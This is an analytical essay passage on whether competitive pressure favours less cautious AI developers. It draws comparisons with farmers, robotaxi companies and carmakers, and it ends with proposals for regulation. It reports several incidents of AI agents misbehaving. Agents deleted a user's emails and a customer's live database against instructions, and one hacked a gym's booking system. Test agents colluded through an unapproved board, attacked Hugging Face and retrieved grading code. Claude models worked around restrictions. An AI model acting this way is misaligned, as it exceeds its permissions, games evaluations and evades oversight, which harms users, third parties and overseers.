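Together, the two studies suggest that people who dislike uncertainty avoid technologies that seem to add to it and hurry to adopt those that seem to reduce it. A bank that is very worried about hackers might be among the first to use AI to find security flaws in its software, but among the last to let an AI system read its email.

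Caution about one danger can also increase another. Liu and Huang (2013), in *Risk preferences and pesticide use by cotton farmers in China*, found that more risk-averse farmers used more pesticide, while those more sensitive to losses used less. Pesticide protects the crop but can harm the person spraying it, so how much a cautious farmer uses depends on whether they are more worried about losing the crop or damaging their health.

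### The first users of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by sending messages, running programs or buying things. An agent with broad access to its user's accounts is the most useful but can also do the most damage.

OpenClaw, a free AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, became very popular within about three months. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps and can read email, change files and run commands. Its documentation warned that no setup was perfectly secure, so at least some of its first users knowingly accepted the danger. Companies with more to lose were warier. *WIRED* reported in February 2026 that Meta and other technology firms had restricted its use at work over security fears.

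Even people who study AI risk were among the early users. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote in February 2026 that OpenClaw had started deleting her emails after she had told it to ask before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it behaved well, but the next step was still too large.

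Later problems involved outsiders too. In June, *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a report that found AI agents as naive as people. Criminals also used OpenClaw's add-on marketplace to spread malware, including two programs that steal information from Apple computers, according to *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026). In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still called OpenClaw very useful but a major security challenge.

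A farmer who plants bad cotton seed mostly loses their own harvest, but an AI agent can harm people who haven't adopted it. In one small incident in August, an OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system and removed another person from a waiting list (Bonk, 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*). The agent had been trying to move its user up the list, and it then apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

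Surveys suggest that many companies also see the danger and go ahead. A survey of 353 technology professionals, published in 2025 by the security company SailPoint, found that 96% considered AI agents a growing risk, while 98% said their organisations planned to use more of them within a year. Among companies that already used agents, 80% said the agents had done things they weren't supposed to do. SailPoint sells software for controlling access, so it benefits from such findings, but the gap between worry and behaviour would remain unless the figures were very wrong.

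Individual programmers were more divided. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 31% used AI agents at work and 38% had no plans to use them. About 81% were concerned about the security and privacy of data when using agents. Neither survey measured how much risk people would accept, and nobody seems to have given the first users of AI agents a lottery test like the one Liu gave farmers. Many of them may simply be programmers who like new tools and can fix their own computers when something breaks.

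### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

If incautious companies have more accidents, and accidents drive companies out of business, the survivors should be more careful than the original group. Driverless cars are a good case to examine because several companies tested similar vehicles on public roads at about the same time.

Uber was the boldest of the three. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. When the state cancelled the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. By March 2018 Uber's cars were struggling to go 13 miles there without a human driver stepping in, according to the *New York Times*, while Waymo's cars averaged about 5,600 miles in California. The companies drove in different places and counted interventions differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain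 a gap of more than 400-fold.

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software did not account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving and cut the crew from two people to one, who was looking at a phone. Arizona suspended Uber's tests. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and in some cities its app now sends customers Waymo's cars.

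Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, expanded quickly in San Francisco in 2023 despite complaints that its cars blocked fire engines. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

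Years before Herzberg's death, Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had seen that people supervising a self-driving car could stop paying attention. When Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on motorways, cameras showed the employees putting on make-up, using their phones and in one case sleeping. Google then dropped the idea of a car that needed a human to take over. Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, but by February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week.

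Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses, and federal regulators opened an investigation after one of its cars hit a child near a school in January 2026, causing minor injuries. But Waymo has the largest robotaxi service in the United States, while its two less cautious rivals no longer build robotaxis. This is a clear counterexample to the strong claim that the least cautious company succeeds first.

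The comparison between Cruise and Waymo is especially useful because both drove in the same city under the same regulator, which suspended Cruise but not Waymo. However, Waymo's caution may not be the main reason it won. It also had a head start and a very rich parent company, while Cruise's parent, General Motors, was rich too but less patient.

Luck played a part as well. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, and Uber's cars had driven about three million miles. Even if Uber's cars were ten times as deadly as ordinary ones, they would have had about a 70% chance of getting that far without killing anyone. So although a fatal accident is strong evidence against a company, a few million miles without one is very little reason to think the company is safe.

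Careful companies can also suffer from a rival's accident. Toyota and Nvidia paused their tests on public roads after Herzberg's death, although neither was involved. If an accident harms every company about equally, it may make the whole industry more cautious, but it won't give the more cautious companies an advantage.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't expect reckless companies to eliminate themselves. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that cutting corners is often competitive. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, after managers downplayed flaws they knew about in a flight control system. Both companies are still giants in very competitive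 industries.

A reckless company can survive getting caught. Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests cost it more than $30 billion in fines, repairs and settlements, yet in 2016, the year after regulators exposed the cheating, it overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker by sales.

Boeing is a weaker example. It developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to answer a new Airbus model, and the plane helped it compete at first, selling thousands. But US regulators then grounded the plane for 20 months, and Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025. Boeing survived partly because airlines that want large jets have only two main suppliers, and Airbus already had years of orders to fill.

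Yudkowsky and Soares also picked two companies that readers have heard of because they survived. A company that eventually fails can still lead its industry at the time that matters. Takata, a Japanese company that was one of the largest makers of airbags, falsified test data about airbags that could explode and throw metal at the driver. It went bankrupt in 2017, but the first explosions had happened more than a decade earlier, and Takata was a leading supplier for most of that time.

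Their AI example is Elon Musk's company xAI, which won a US Defense Department contract in July 2025 while a version of its Grok chatbot was still calling itself Adolf Hitler. A company can therefore win an important customer despite an embarrassing failure. But the example isn't evidence that recklessness puts a company ahead, since Grok models still trail the most advanced ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the behaviour of Volkswagen and Boeing mainly to the pressure to sell better products sooner and more cheaply than their competitors. If they are right, removing one offender wouldn't help much, because the remaining companies would face the same pressure.

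### When accidents favour caution

An accident can only count against a company if people notice it. Herzberg's death in the Uber crash was national news within a day. Volkswagen's extra pollution went undetected for years, and nobody could say whose asthma a particular car had made worse. An AI agent that deletes a database does harm that is easier to notice, as in the Uber crash, while the harm from one that quietly copies passwords may be hard to detect or trace, as with Volkswagen's pollution.

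People also have to know whose fault the accident was. Tesla sells cars that steer themselves but tells drivers to keep watching the road, so after a crash it can blame the driver. It took until August 2025 for a Florida jury to find Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and order it to pay $243 million. Responsibility for an OpenClaw accident could be even harder to settle. The user gave the agent access, volunteers wrote much of its code, another company may have built the AI model inside it, and a criminal may have written the add-on.

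For an accident to remove a reckless company, the company must also lose more than it gained. California could end Cruise's business in San Francisco with one order, and General Motors could decide that a new product wasn't worth continuing. Volkswagen's fines were enormous, but it could pay them by selling cars. Liability law can make an accident more expensive, but only up to what the company can pay.

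An accident can quickly make a developer more careful without driving it out of business. In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it not to change anything. The customer described the incident publicly, and nobody disputed whose agent it was. The embarrassment made Replit more careful, and it soon announced that it would keep test data and live data separate.

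Accidents also have to happen before the race is over. Suppose careful companies need six years to build an advanced AI system and bold ones need four. If each bold company has a 20% chance every year of an accident that closes it, a single bold company will beat the careful ones only 41% of the time. But with five bold companies whose accidents are independent, at least one will beat the careful ones 93% of the time.

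| Yearly chance that an accident closes a bold company | One bold company: it finishes first | Five bold companies: one of them finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | more than 99% |
| 20% | 41% | 93% |
| 50% | 6% | 28% |

In the 20% case, accidents close about three of the five bold companies on average, but a bold company still almost always finishes first. If the first accident instead leads a regulator to stop every company with similar practices, a bold company finishes first only if all five avoid accidents for four years, which has a probability of about 1%.

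All of this assumes that the rest of the world survives the accident. Robotaxi companies could learn from Herzberg's death, and regulators could act on it, because the harm was limited to one family. An AI accident that killed most people would leave no careful companies to take over the market. Smaller accidents might not prepare anyone for one that large. A company whose agents delete customers' files will hear about it within hours and fix the problem. It could become very good at preventing that kind of failure while learning almost nothing about a disaster that can happen only once.

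## Whether the leading AI companies are less cautious than the rest

In the most detailed independent rating, the leading AI companies do better on safety than the companies behind them. They should do worse if selection made the frontier less cautious than the field. But the rating has some serious weaknesses, and the comparison looks different when it includes how companies behaved in 2022, what went wrong in 2026, and organisations that never joined the race.

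### Nine companies ranked twice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the largest risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts used 37 indicators in six areas: testing for dangerous abilities, harm already done, safety frameworks, plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed people, internal governance, and openness. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

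The table shows these scores next to the score of each company's best model on Artificial Analysis' capability index at the end of October, as copied in *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*.

| Company | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 59.4 | 1 | 2.01 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 58.4 | 2 | 2.66 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 56.9 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 |
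| Meta | 49.7 | 4 | 1.32 | 4 |
| xAI | 35.0 | 5 | 0.65 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 33.6 | 6 | 0.87 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 32.5 | 7 | 0.47 | 8 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 31.7 | 8 | 0.88 | 5 |
| Mistral | 26.0 | 9 | 0.33 | 9 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from −1 if one is the reverse of the other to +1 if they are identical. With n companies and a difference d between each company's two ranks, it is

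1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/720, or +0.83. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation this far from zero would occur less than 1% of the time. But with only nine companies, the estimate is imprecise, and a rough 95% range runs from 0.35 to 0.97. That range also assumes the companies are a random sample, whereas the institute chose them mainly because their models were among the most capable.

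Most of the correlation comes from the gap between the top four companies and the other five. It is only 0.4 within the top four and 0.3 within the other five. Among the three frontier companies alone, it was −0.5 at the end of October and +1 by 18 November, when Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third. The safety scores hadn't changed, so the comparison is no use for judging which of the three is held back by caution or helped by a lack of it.

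The correlation for all nine companies is more stable, though it also changes with the data used. The November order raises it to 0.88. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that in August xAI was level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. xAI has a failing safety grade, so placing it level with OpenAI in the table lowers the correlation to 0.74. The safety index also leaves out Moonshot AI, whose best model scored 46 in October, well ahead of xAI's. If Moonshot were added with the worst safety score, the correlation would be 0.70.

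None of these changes makes the correlation negative. The strong claim that the least cautious developer develops advanced AI first has particularly weak support, because Mistral has both the lowest safety score and the weakest model of the nine.

Other ratings measure narrower things. SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests models instead of companies. It combines how often a model refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones, with how often it answers similar but harmless requests. The index is useful to a business choosing a chatbot, but a company could score very well on it while taking large risks in what it builds next.

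### What a good grade leaves out

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire are the five with the highest safety scores. If answering had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises scores directly, since it is one of the 37 indicators and gives the experts more to reward. This was the first edition of the index in which xAI didn't answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The experts also criticised xAI for weak testing and over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale, which are worse problems than a missing questionnaire.

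Companies also score higher on several other indicators if they publish more. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that does no testing from one that tests thoroughly but doesn't publish the results, and the institute admits that it can't verify what companies report. Using only the grades for harm already done is a partial check, because they depend more on how models behave and on what has gone wrong. These grades still rise with capability, but the correlation drops from 0.83 to 0.69. Meta does noticeably worse on this measure, and Z.ai and Alibaba do better.

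A large company can also hire people to write frameworks, run tests and answer questionnaires. This can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba is huge and scored 0.87. But it fits the earlier example, in which developers with more resources are both faster and more cautious, though any of them could go faster by taking fewer precautions. The ratings can't show whether AI companies could also go faster that way, because they don't compare companies with equal resources.

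Scrutiny can lower a grade as well as raise it. Hundreds of millions of people use the leaders' chatbots, so journalists and lawyers are more likely to hear about failures. The experts marked OpenAI and Google down over lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides. A small company's chatbot might do as much harm per user without attracting a lawsuit.

The most important problem is that the leaders have more dangerous models to manage. Suppose the leading company's model would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster without safeguards, and its safeguards remove 80% of that risk. A weaker rival's model would have a 1% chance, and its safeguards remove 30%. The leader takes far more precautions and deserves a better grade, but its model still has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 0.7% for the rival's.

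This difference has already mattered in practice. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system. When Anthropic released a successor with more safeguards in June, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. Mistral had no model that powerful, so it didn't need safeguards for one. But followers tend to reach the same abilities some months later, and a company without a framework or a serious testing team will then be badly prepared.

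No company scored above a C+ overall. On preparing for AI that could exceed human abilities, the three leaders got a D or D+ and the other six failed. The experts found that the leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" for such systems and scored higher mainly because of their research. They also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

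Some criteria are open to dispute. Companies get credit, for example, for endorsing a statement that the institute itself organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated wouldn't count endorsing it as good practice. But dropping one indicator out of 37 wouldn't close the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33.

### Who built chatbots and who released them

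By 2022 several companies had chatbots that could hold a convincing conversation, and they made different decisions about releasing them. Those decisions show which companies were willing to go first, unlike ratings from 2026, which compare companies that are already racing.

| Company | Chatbot | Built or announced | Open to the general public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Meena, then LaMDA | January 2020 | March 2023, as Bard |
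| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Underlying model trained by early 2022 | November 2022 |
| Anthropic | Claude | Spring 2022 | July 2023, after a limited release in March |
| Meta | BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | August 2022, in the United States |
| DeepMind | Sparrow | September 2022 | Never |
| Character.AI | Character.AI | 2022 | September 2022 |

Google was well ahead in building chatbots. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had wanted to let the public use their chatbot, but executives refused because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left and founded Character.AI. By late 2022, Google was letting small groups try its language model LaMDA, but only in a few restricted demonstrations.

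DeepMind, then separate from Google's own AI researchers, treated its chatbot Sparrow as a research project. People who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules succeeded 8% of the time. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had chosen to use the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

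Leading companies were also cautious because they feared for their reputations. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told employees in December 2022 that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because people trusted its answers, according to CNBC. Yann LeCun of Meta said that both companies had "a lot to lose" from systems that made things up. Meta had recently had this problem with Galactica, a model for writing about science, which it put online on 15 November. The model produced plausible nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public version within three days.

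OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. It had planned to release a stronger model, GPT-4, early the next year, but its executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, the *New York Times* reported. In mid-November they told staff to get one ready in about two weeks, using an older model. So even the company that started the rush was partly responding to competitors, or to what it imagined they would do. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, later said the directors learned of the launch from Twitter.

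OpenAI had some reason to think launching ChatGPT was safe. Outside developers could already pay to use similar models, and the company saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview. It was much more patient with GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023, after months of testing and adjustment. So its haste with the weaker model doesn't prove it would have been as hasty with every model.

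ChatGPT's launch affected rivals much more than it directly affected safety. Google's management declared a "code red", and in January 2023 the *Times* reported on an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted when releasing AI. Google announced Bard on 6 February, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg later reported that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled colleagues who judged that Bard wasn't ready. Google replied that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard, then had to limit the length of conversations because the chatbot insulted and threatened some users.

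Google had the same chief executive before and after ChatGPT, so its reduced caution afterwards looks like an effect of competitive pressure. The decision to release first looks more like selection. As with face recognition, several companies could have released a capable chatbot, and those that did had less to lose or were more confident that little would go wrong. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, praised Anthropic for not joining the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Sam Altman objected to Toner, an OpenAI board member, criticising the company in public.

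Releasing a chatbot first didn't determine which companies would lead later. Google and Anthropic held theirs back in 2022, and both are at the frontier in 2026, along with OpenAI. Meta and Character.AI opened chatbots to the public before OpenAI did, and neither is at the frontier now. Google and Anthropic lost users and publicity by waiting, but they could recover because they kept improving their models in private. A company that had stopped building models would have found it much harder to catch up.

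### What went wrong in 2026

The *AI Safety Index* used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect the year's best-known incidents. It rated OpenAI highest for assessing risks, partly because OpenAI tested its models for a wide range of dangers, but one of those tests became dangerous itself in July.

AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR, the outside evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers. OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July five agents had also run commands on its own research computers, changed test settings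 and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which suggests that it saw the attack as a surprise it could learn from. But California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Whether the attack was foreseeable matters for judging OpenAI's caution, because even a careful company can miss a danger that nobody could reasonably have expected. California's claim is only an allegation, but the lawsuit may bring out internal documents showing what OpenAI's staff expected before the test.

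Anthropic's tests also affected outsiders. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, one of the smaller Claude models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a stronger response than that description would seem to require.

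The leaders also run more agents, have more capable ones and look harder for trouble, so these cases don't show that they are the least cautious companies. Suppose two companies' models each take 100 unintended actions in a year. One company checks its records thoroughly, finds 80 and publishes them, while the other finds five and publishes none. The first will look far worse in the news. Smaller developers have incidents too. The Future of Life Institute mentions an Alibaba agent that acted without permission, though the experts thought Alibaba had handled the problem properly.

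The incidents show that two of the three frontier companies ran tests on systems they couldn't fully contain. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police hadn't agreed to take part, and no regulator had approved the tests that affected them. By the standard the public applies to medicine, this is incautious, regardless of what DeepSeek or Mistral may be doing.

On 18 November people began signing a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, which organised it, counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic had justified that decision partly by what its rivals were doing.

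According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. With such different views, they probably didn't all sign for the same reason. Some may think Anthropic is reckless, while others may just dislike its claim to be safer than its competitors.

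Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had ranked Anthropic first for safety four months earlier but gave it only a C+. A company can be the most careful of the nine and still not be careful enough. The statement is better evidence that many informed people reject the level of risk Anthropic takes than that its rivals take less.

### Developers that give their models away

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral are known for releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their average score on the *AI Safety Index* is 0.64, compared with 2.32 for the three frontier companies, and none of the four has published a safety framework of its own. Compared with these four, the frontier companies are much more cautious.

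A good reason to hold open-weight developers to a high standard is that they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, or run it without the filters that many companies place around their own models. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without such filters because a determined user wouldn't switch them on.

The case for open-weight developers is that outside researchers can examine their models without permission, and that no single company controls those models. The index has no indicator that directly rewards this. Open-weight developers are also behind the frontier. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that Mistral's latest model trailed open models from four Chinese companies, which themselves trail the frontier. A company that releases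 a model similar to those its rivals have sold for months can see how badly those earlier releases went. This gives the public some of the benefits of a delay, even if the company would have released its model sooner if it could have.

The difference may also lie in risk perception. The experts found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. If Mistral believes that its models can't do serious harm, its lack of precautions doesn't show that it would accept serious harm. Leaders of the frontier companies describe the danger of advanced AI in alarming terms but keep developing it. Because the grades measure only precautions, a follower that takes few of them because it sees little danger could score worse than a frontier company and still have a lower risk tolerance.

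If an open-weight developer reached the frontier, the comparison could change quickly. It would bring its present habits to a much more powerful model, unless new rules or a scare changed them first. The positive correlation in the table reflects the companies that lead now, and the next leader may not be like them.

### Organisations that chose not to build

The ratings cover only companies that decided to build advanced AI. All nine are less cautious than organisations that could have built it but declined because of the danger.

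Few organisations clearly belong in that group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian non-profit, comes close. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to build AI smarter than people as soon as possible. Within a few years he had decided that such a system could be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to make it safe. The institute began researching that problem instead, and it now campaigns for an international halt. It stopped trying to build the technology because it came to fear it, which is the selection the claim describes. But it never had the money to compete with Google, so carrying on would have made little difference to the frontier.

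Many rich organisations have stayed out of frontier AI for reasons other than caution. Apple could afford to compete, but in January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini. Its decision to buy instead of build is little evidence of how it sees the risk of catastrophe. Most universities can't afford the computing power. Counting every organisation without a frontier model as cautious would make the builders look like a reckless minority, when many of the others never had the option to build one.

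A fair comparison would start with the organisations that had enough money and skill to enter the field at a particular time, such as 2015, when OpenAI started. Researchers would need to find out which of them seriously considered building advanced AI, how dangerous each thought it was, and why some decided against it. Board minutes and interviews could provide some of this evidence, though people who declined may now remember themselves as more principled than they were. Until someone does that work, the finding that frontier companies score better than their followers doesn't rule out a large selection effect, in which the companies that entered the field were all less cautious than the organisations that stayed out.

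## Measures that could stop incaution from paying

Governments, investors and employees can still change what the companies already in the AI race gain by taking risks. Some measures counter selection by changing who gets permission, money and authority, while others counter competitive pressure by binding all the competitors at once.

### Permission before training or release

A regulator who can refuse permission takes the decision away from the most optimistic lab. In the earlier example of five labs considering a harmful release, at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. If the release also needs approval from a regulator who judges about as well as a single lab and makes independent errors, the chance of a release falls to 9%. But the regulator would also refuse 16% of releases that would do as much good as this one does harm.

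Most of that benefit depends on the regulator's independence. A regulator that has only the applicant's own tests to judge by will tend to repeat the applicant's mistakes, so the chance of a harmful release could be almost as high as before.

New drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors all need approval before they go into use, but frontier AI mostly doesn't. Since 2023 China has made companies register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch, though the assessment is largely about illegal and politically sensitive content. In the United States, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of an Anthropic model in June 2026, but only after its release.

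Approval just before release would also come too late for dangers that arise during testing, as in the Hugging Face attack. A regulator could instead require permission before training, but with no model to test yet, it could check only the developer's security and containment plans. Requiring permission for each slightly larger step would be more like a drug trial, in which doses rise gradually.

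Someone also has to look inside the companies, and Dario Amodei has proposed outside evaluators who work there with the access of an employee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how useful and how frustrating such access can be. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable in a race, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word for much of the argument.

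An approval system can also become too strict, because the public blames regulators for allowing disasters but rarely for delaying benefits. Or it can come to favor the largest companies, which can afford the paperwork and employ most of the people who understand the technology.

### Liability and insurance

Liability lowers what investors and founders can expect to earn from a risky company. Suppose a shortcut would earn a company $2 billion but add a 1% chance of an accident causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the gain. But if the company can pay only $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected cost is only $1 billion, so it takes the shortcut.

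Liability would deter the company only if it could pay more than $200 billion. A start-up that could pay only $10 billion would face an expected cost of $100 million, so it would take the same shortcut for a twentieth of the gain. Liability therefore restrains rich companies more than those with little to lose, such as Clearview AI in its early years.

Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap. If the company had to insure itself for $300 billion, a fair premium for the added risk would be $3 billion, and the shortcut would no longer pay. But the insurer would have to notice the shortcut and cover roughly twice what insurers worldwide paid for natural disasters in 2024. Some insurers have instead begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

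The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all the other plants must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects their plants. But the law limits what operators owe, so the public would bear most of the cost of a very large accident.

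The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for small AI accidents that could easily have been much worse. If the shortcut also had a 10% chance of causing a small accident, extra damages of more than $10 billion for that accident would make the shortcut unprofitable. The company could afford that, unlike the trillion dollars. However, some disasters may happen without a smaller accident first, and courts would have to estimate how much worse an accident could have been.

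A company is also usually liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, which is hard to define when the whole industry takes the same shortcut. Courts can still find an entire industry careless, as in 1932, when an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not carrying working radios, although hardly any tugs had them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack raises a similar issue, because it depends partly on what a careful developer should have foreseen.

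Amodei wants federal law to leave existing liability intact, so that a company couldn't defend itself just by showing that it had followed the safety rules. He also thinks liability isn't enough by itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One limit of liability is that nobody could bring a lawsuit after human extinction.

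### A smaller prize

Taking away part of the winnings also makes a gamble less attractive. If a lab that would accept any risk below 20% has to give away half its gain from success, its limit falls to 11%. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies have to make this promise before anyone knows who will win, because the eventual winner would have no reason to make it afterward.

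OpenAI has tried two versions of this idea. The cap on its first investors' returns lasted only until 2025. Its 2018 charter promised that if another careful, like-minded project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. That would shrink the prize for winning, since the loser would share in the project. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was careful and close enough. With three companies often weeks apart, each can easily decide that the condition hasn't been met.

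Sharing money does little if the competitors want something else, such as military power or control over how AI turns out. A joint project would also share control. It would reduce the number of competitors too, but race models give different results on the effect of that. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The plan let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, refused.

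### Whistleblowers, boards and vetting

Worried employees can make a lab more careful only if they can speak up without losing too much. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused. OpenAI dropped the condition after the news site *Vox* reported it.

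California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to punish employees in safety roles for reporting a catastrophic danger. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, so it might not protect someone whose employer objected to their contacts with METR, as Tomek Korbak says OpenAI did. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, has launched its own whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

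An independent board can act on a warning if it can withstand the reaction. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but most of the staff sided with him, and many employees owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company has the right to choose most of the directors. This arrangement has not yet faced a public conflict like OpenAI's.

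Governments could also vet the people who make the decisions. British banks, for example, need a regulator's approval before they appoint senior managers. Such vetting can fail. In 2010 the regulator interviewed Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, for 90 minutes and approved him as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank had a £1.5 billion hole in its capital.

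Vetting for caution would be harder than vetting for competence. A candidate for chief executive has a reason to appear careful, and a measure of risk tolerance did not predict how people behaved in the race experiment. It may be more useful to make a named person answerable for each decision to train or release a model, as Britain has done with bank managers since 2016. That would give the person a reason to be careful, whatever their temperament.

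### Should cautious people work at AI labs?

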